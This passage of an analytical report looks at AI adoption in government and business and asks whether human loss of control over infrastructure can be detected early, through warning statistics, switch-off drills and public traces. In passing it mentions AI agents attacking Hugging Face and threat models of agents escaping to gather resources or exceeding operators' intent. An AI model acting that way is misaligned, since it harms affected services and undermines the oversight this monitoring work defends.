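Most of the delivered services belong to individual emirates, so they do not obviously count towards the federal target. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency, gives these examples:

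- Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. It handles 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from reading a form to deciding the case.
- Ajman completed its first trade-licence renewal by agentic AI in July. The assistant notifies the customer and, if the tenancy contract has also expired, arranges that renewal first.
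- Dubai's electricity and water authority says that it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days.

The Dubai figure is weaker evidence of a sudden transformation than it sounds, because 13 of those 16 services rely on the same system for matching payments to accounts. That system may save staff a great deal of work, but it is closer to one change affecting 13 services than to 13 separate changes. Counting services also gives a rarely used certificate the same weight as an electricity connection that every household needs.

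The Ajman example involves an adoption externality, because each department that connects makes the system more useful to the others. An agent that renews trade licences, for instance, can do more once it has access to the municipality's tenancy records. But the prime minister has ordered all departments to take part, so rapid adoption in the Emirates would be evidence that a determined government can impose a technology. It would be weak evidence of whether departments elsewhere would follow one another.

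Each federal agent has to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and AI systems audit the logs. This should help officials find and reverse a wrong decision. It also makes every agent depend on a single system, and Al Olama doesn't say in his published remarks whether the agents would stop or keep running unmonitored if the tower failed.

The UAE government has many AI suppliers. Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and local companies such as Presight among those training its staff, and Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* counts 17 partners in the wider programme. These partners are not all interchangeable, since a company that runs training courses cannot take over a tax system.

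Government services may, for now, be easier to return to manual work than a port. A minister has said that 99% of the country's government services were already digital, so if an AI agent failed, customers would still have an online form and a clerk. That would change if the government cut the clerks' jobs. The training programme teaches employees to work with AI, but keeping their ability to work without it is not among its published aims.

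Raymond Khoury, a consultant who has advised governments in the region, calls such national goals difficult to meet. "Even if these goals are halfway met, that's a major undertaking," he told The National (*Moving early on AI put UAE at front of digital race*, 2026). He thinks older governments have a harder task because their existing computer systems are hard to connect.

### Benefits, contracts and draft documents elsewhere

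Most governments are more cautious about who makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A caseworker then decides each case, but the software still influences who waits longer for money, because only flagged applicants face the extra check.

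The Pentagon is testing AI that drafts routine language for procurement contracts. According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley estimates that about 90% of the terms in such agreements are standard. Drafting them automatically would save time without giving up much control, provided that someone reads the other 10%. Albania went much further, at least on paper, in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. No count of the tenders it has decided seems to be public.

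Eleven US federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These figures are self-reported, and an experiment with five staff counts the same as a tool for a whole department. Several civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly, which suggests that many of these tools were still aids that staff could do without, although some agencies may have accepted slower work or moved straight to another model.

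### What surveys of firms add

Surveys suggest that ordinary businesses are adopting AI more slowly than the military. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that 22% of US firms used AI at the end of July, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question. If adoption followed a logistic curve at that pace, it would take about twelve years to go from 10% to 90%. Because both percentages are rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from nine to sixteen years, and the pace could change.

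Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding AI agents beyond trials, compared with 27% a year earlier. The same calculation gives about seven and a half years for these firms. A ministry that needs two years to introduce a rule would have time to respond at either pace if it was watching the right firms.

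Profits have not kept up with adoption. The share of firms in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Some firms may have bought tools that do not work well, which they could still cancel. Others may not yet have reorganised their work around the tools, like early factories that installed an electric motor without rearranging their machines, and may see gains later. Competition may also have forced firms to pass the savings on to customers, in which case they could not afford to stop using the tools.

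These surveys are poor measures of control. A firm may count as an AI user because one employee drafts e-mails with a chatbot, so the share of firms that let AI negotiate or schedule is presumably well below 22%. But a few large firms handle much of the freight, so their choices affect a disproportionate share of loads.

It is similarly uncertain how often two automated systems deal with each other. Even if every US firm that used AI had a negotiating agent, and firms dealt with one another at random, both sides would be using agents in fewer than 5% of dealings. If large firms trade mostly with each other and 40% of them had agents, the figure would be 16%. It could be much higher on a particular freight platform, and national surveys would not show this even if nearly every load there already passed from one agent to another.

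## Whether a threshold can be seen before it is crossed

Surveys of adoption measure how many organisations use AI, but not how close any of them is to a threshold. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which lets an outside observer estimate how close they are. Ecologists call this slower recovery critical slowing down, and have looked for it in lakes and beehives. Switching off a system's automation is a more direct way to test whether people still control it.

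### Slower recovery as a warning

If a storm leaves ships queuing outside a port with spare capacity, the port clears the queue in days. A port near its limit may still be clearing it when the next storm comes. As a port nears its limit, the length of its queue therefore varies more widely, and the length this week becomes a better guide to the length next week. Someone could notice both changes without knowing the port's capacity.

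In the simplest model, $x$ is the distance from the normal state, $\lambda$ is the recovery rate, and random shocks of strength $\sigma$ keep disturbing the system:

$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $dW$ stands for the shocks. The correlation between two measurements taken $\Delta t$ apart, called the autocorrelation, and the variance are

$$\text{autocorrelation} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

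*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the typical recovery time as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the recovery rate. If $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1 per week, the recovery time lengthens from one week to ten, the weekly autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. At the threshold, $\lambda$ reaches zero and disturbances stop fading. Kikuchi uses the same variance formula in his model of how banks adopt payment systems, but not to look for warnings.

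The imaginary coordination tool from the earlier table of prices and adopters also shows critical slowing down. If a few extra organisations try the tool for no particular reason, the share of this extra adoption left after one round of decisions is 5% at a price of €85,000, 17% at €80,000, 37% at €77,000 and 72% at €75,000. At about €74,700, where adoption jumps, the extra adoption no longer fades. An analyst who tracked how quickly it faded would have a warning while total adoption was still around 4%.

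But this works only because the price falls in small steps. If the supplier cut it from €85,000 to €74,000 at once, adoption would start rising rapidly even though every disturbance before the cut had been fading quickly.

### Lakes and beehives

The best evidence for these signals comes from experiments on whole lakes. Krueger and colleagues describe one in which researchers altered a lake's food web. Variance and autocorrelation rose and recovery slowed more than a year before the lake completed its shift to a new state. In another, researchers added nutrients until the indicators crossed limits set in advance and then stopped, which reversed a developing bloom of cyanobacteria. The warning in that case came early enough to act on, but in both experiments the researchers knew exactly what was driving the change because they were causing it.

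Warning signals have been harder to interpret in lakes outside experiments. In five well-documented natural shifts, indicators often gave a warning, sometimes years ahead, but they agreed poorly with one another. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined combined records of plant plankton and of animal plankton from nine lakes. They classified only four of the 18 records as critical transitions, the kind of jump these signals are meant to precede. Even with data processing chosen to favour the signals, the best method was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and the uncertainty around both figures included 50%, the accuracy expected from chance.

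A machine-learning model in the same study flagged 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a transition, but it also flagged 80% of those that were not. If a regulator used a detector with these error rates on 200 ports, five of which were near a threshold, the detector would flag four or five of those five and about 156 of the other 195.

A test on bees gave similarly weak results. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five hives that collapsed from a mite infestation with five treated hives that stayed nearly free of mites. They scored each indicator by the chance that a collapsing hive would show a stronger signal than a healthy one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

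| Indicator | Daily temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With ten hives, none of these scores is precise. But the researchers also simulated colonies in which the signals exist in theory. One year of simulated data never produced a lasting, statistically significant warning. With longer records, a warning took about 1,600 days of data, or almost four and a half years, while mites can destroy a colony in one or two.

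The plain average did best in both columns, which suggests that simple measures may also work well for infrastructure. A port that wants to know whether it is losing its fallback capacity should probably count the planners who can still plan by hand before calculating autocorrelations.

### Thresholds that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs when a slow change reduces a system's stability. A large shock, or a change too fast for the system to follow, can push it across a threshold while it is still recovering quickly from small shocks. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, came too soon after their first contact for weekly figures to show a trend. A supplier's decision to withdraw a service is a similar shock. The Russian units' Starlink connections could have been steady until SpaceX cut them off.

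The signals can also appear when no threshold is near. If fuel prices became more erratic, hauliers' use of a freight tool might swing more widely even though it still recovered from each disturbance as fast as before. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) adds that persistent outside disturbances that change over time can imitate critical slowing down. In some models, recovery speeds up before the jump, so an analyst who watches only for rising variance would miss the warning.

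Thresholds are even harder to see in advance in systems with many linked parts. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which a warning is possible for the first of two connected systems but not for the second, which the first then tips. A power company might therefore have warning of its own trouble while a port that depends on it has none. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the usual warning signals in a system with several variables may emerge only very close to the threshold.

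Records of how organisations use AI are also short. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest using at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. With monthly data, one estimate requires two and a half to four years of records, and identifying a trend requires several estimates.

Testing the signals on past collapses creates a subtler problem. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations whose conditions never changed, so no threshold was approaching. A few populations died out anyway by chance. Of 266 such populations, many showed the warning signals of rising variance or autocorrelation just before they collapsed.

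This happens because a stable population tends to return to its usual size. To die out by chance, it has to suffer a quick run of losses before it can recover, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that the signals work.

The title refers to a mistake in court. A prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and the jury wrongly concludes that the accused is very unlikely to be innocent. But in a large city, several innocent people may match. Likewise, a chance collapse may be rare, but a researcher who searches the historical record for collapses will find some. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid the problem because researchers also see the copies that survived.

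### What "tipping point" means for a society

Some researchers object to looking for tipping points in societies at all. Krueger and colleagues report complaints that writers on social change use the term too freely. Its definitions conflict, since one well-known version includes gradual change while another requires a threshold, reinforcing feedback and a lasting result. The properties associated with the term also rarely occur together. An abrupt change can be easy to reverse, while a gradual one can be hard to undo, and either may be unpredictable.

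A threshold may also change over time. Sociologists studied American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the share of black residents passed some level. Early studies found no universal level. Later ones found that the level differed by city and was linked to racial attitudes, but between 1970 and 2010 these attitudes became less important and access to housing elsewhere became more important. A threshold measured in 1970 could therefore have been a poor guide by 2010. The threshold for an AI tool could change in the same way if a new law or a rival product gave customers an alternative.

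Belief in a threshold can also do harm. Some towns limited how many minority residents could move in, supposedly to keep a neighbourhood from tipping. Critics of the segregation models say the models leave out discriminatory laws and differences in wealth, which makes segregation look like the result of private preferences alone. A company selling a coordination tool has a reason to announce that the market is about to tip, because customers who believe it may sign before checking whether they can leave.

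Social thresholds may still exist despite these criticisms. Granovetter's model specifies what would produce one, and the market for Bund futures did collapse quickly. But the criticisms show that an official who wants to prevent a loss of control should not wait for proof of a tipping point, because a port that can no longer plan by hand has a problem whether it lost the ability suddenly or gradually.

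### Switching it off on purpose

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend deliberate small disturbances as a more direct measure of recovery, because the researcher knows their size and timing. For an automated system, the disturbance can be a planned switch-off. If a port turns off its planning tool once a year and needs two hours to get ships moving the first year, three the second and five the third, the increase in recovery time is a warning that the port can recognize without statistical analysis.

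Until February 2025, the power grids of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were synchronised with Russia's, and a control centre in Moscow regulated their frequency. In April 2023 Lithuania's grid operator, Litgrid, cut the country's synchronous links for several hours to test whether it could balance supply and demand alone, and it succeeded. In February 2025 all three countries disconnected, ran their grids independently for about a day and then joined the continental European grid.

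Most of the cost was in preparing the grid to pass the test. The whole move, including new lines and machines to steady the frequency, cost about €1.6 billion, roughly three quarters of it from the European Union. The 2023 test took place on a mild spring Saturday, so it was weaker evidence of how the grid would perform in a winter emergency.

People who expect a test may do better than they would in a real emergency. In a 2013 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when each event came in the form they knew from training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. An organisation that announces every drill a month ahead therefore learns little about how well its staff would handle an unexpected emergency.

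The power to override needs a different test, since a low count of overrides is ambiguous, as in Qingdao. A manager can learn whether staff are still checking plans by planting a few bad ones and counting how many they catch. Airport security already uses a similar test, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags and supervisors learn which screeners notice them. A port would have to make sure that a planted plan could never reach a crane.

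Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when nobody has rehearsed stopping a system. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers in the summer of 2012. On 1 August the eighth server ran an old program that kept sending orders. Staff had authority over every machine but did not know which one was at fault. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then ran the old program too. In about 45 minutes Knight made trades that cost it more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts.

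Until that morning, Knight's managers had little reason to doubt that they could stop their own software. Fallback capacity can disappear just as quietly, because an organisation uses it only when something else has failed. A password expires, a spare radio breaks, or the last person who knows a procedure retires, and ordinary work goes on as before. Suppose there is a chance $q$ each year that a port loses its ability to plan by hand, and that nobody tests it. After $t$ years, the chance that the ability is gone is

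$$1-(1-q)^t$$

If $q$ is 10%, this comes to 65% after ten years. If the port tests once a year and repairs whatever it finds, the ability is missing only about 5% of the time, since a loss goes unnoticed for six months on average.

Passing a few tests does not rule out a high failure rate. A port that fails about one drill in five still has roughly a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row.

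Tests also cost money and can cause accidents. If planning by hand halves a port's throughput, the port loses two days of work from four one-day switch-offs a year, or about 0.5% of its annual capacity. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. The operators had disabled several safety systems for the test. A port can limit the danger by starting with one berth on a quiet day and agreeing beforehand when to stop. Compulsory practice can maintain staff's skills between tests.

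### Watching from outside

A regulator or a journalist usually can't switch off somebody else's system. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose looking for loss of control in public information instead. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and arms control, and listed 12 kinds of trace that AI systems might leave. They cover two threats: an AI agent that escapes and gathers resources, and an agent legitimately deployed by an institution that goes beyond what its operators intended. The second threat needs no new capabilities, so they want most of the early effort to go there.

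The table lists six of the traces. The second and third columns are inferences, because Bollinger and colleagues did not sort the traces by the mechanisms that could shift control over infrastructure.

| Public trace | What it could help detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | Spreading adoption and dependence on one supplier | Whether people still approve decisions |
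| Conversations that users share | Agents that deceive people or ignore instructions | Dealings between two companies' agents |
| Network traffic to AI providers | Dependence on a few providers, bursts of agent activity | Models that run on local computers |
| Unexpected connections or copies | Agents that cooperate or spread without permission | Activity inside a private network |
| Public code and leaked keys | Shared components that could fail together | Private code |
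| Databases of AI incidents | Failures at a shared supplier or between networks | Weakness that has not yet caused a failure |

Shared conversations are among the easiest traces to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has documented hundreds of incidents from them. But the count will rise as more people use AI, even if each system behaves as well as before, so it needs to be compared with the amount of use. People also post strange conversations more often than dull ones.

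Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to AI providers the most reliable place to look, because a small number of cloud companies handle most of the computing for advanced models. They write that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but this seems inconsistent with their remark that cloud companies are the ones able to see it. They also rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections as low for outsiders and high only with a regulator's powers. Monitoring that depends on a few large companies would be less independent than they hope, particularly since some of those companies also build AI.

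Remedies for supplier dependence can conflict with monitoring. A port that runs its own copy of a model is harder to cut off, but it sends less traffic for anyone to observe.

The proposal is more convincing about gradual change. Bollinger and colleagues point out that people check a useful agent less and less, and hand over authority they never meant to give. They therefore want monitors to study how people respond to an agent as well as what it does. Chin and colleagues' view that control comes in levels also supports monitoring gradual change. If they are right, a monitor should measure how much control has shifted instead of just signalling that it has. It could report what share of decisions take effect without approval, how many planted errors staff catch, and how many days the organisation would need to replace the tool.

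A scale can still have a limit that matters. The logistics agency in the earlier example could no longer refuse its supplier's demands once the number of tasks reached a definite level. An official who knew the agency's replacement time, notice period and fallback capacity could see that limit approaching without a theory of tipping points.

None of the 12 traces would directly show that a port had lost the ability to plan by hand. A shrinking wage bill might be a sign of it, but only a drill would show for certain. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and say that nobody has validated them against a confirmed loss of control. So far, the clearest example of outsiders detecting a harmful pattern among automated systems is the study of German petrol prices, which depended on a law requiring every station to report its prices.

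A similar law could require operators of essential systems to publish the date and length of their last switch-off test and how much of their normal work they managed during it. But a hostile state could use the full results to choose which ports to attack, and a supplier could use them to find out which customers depend on it too heavily to leave. Operators could instead give the details to a regulator, which would publish only sector totals and check that each test took place.
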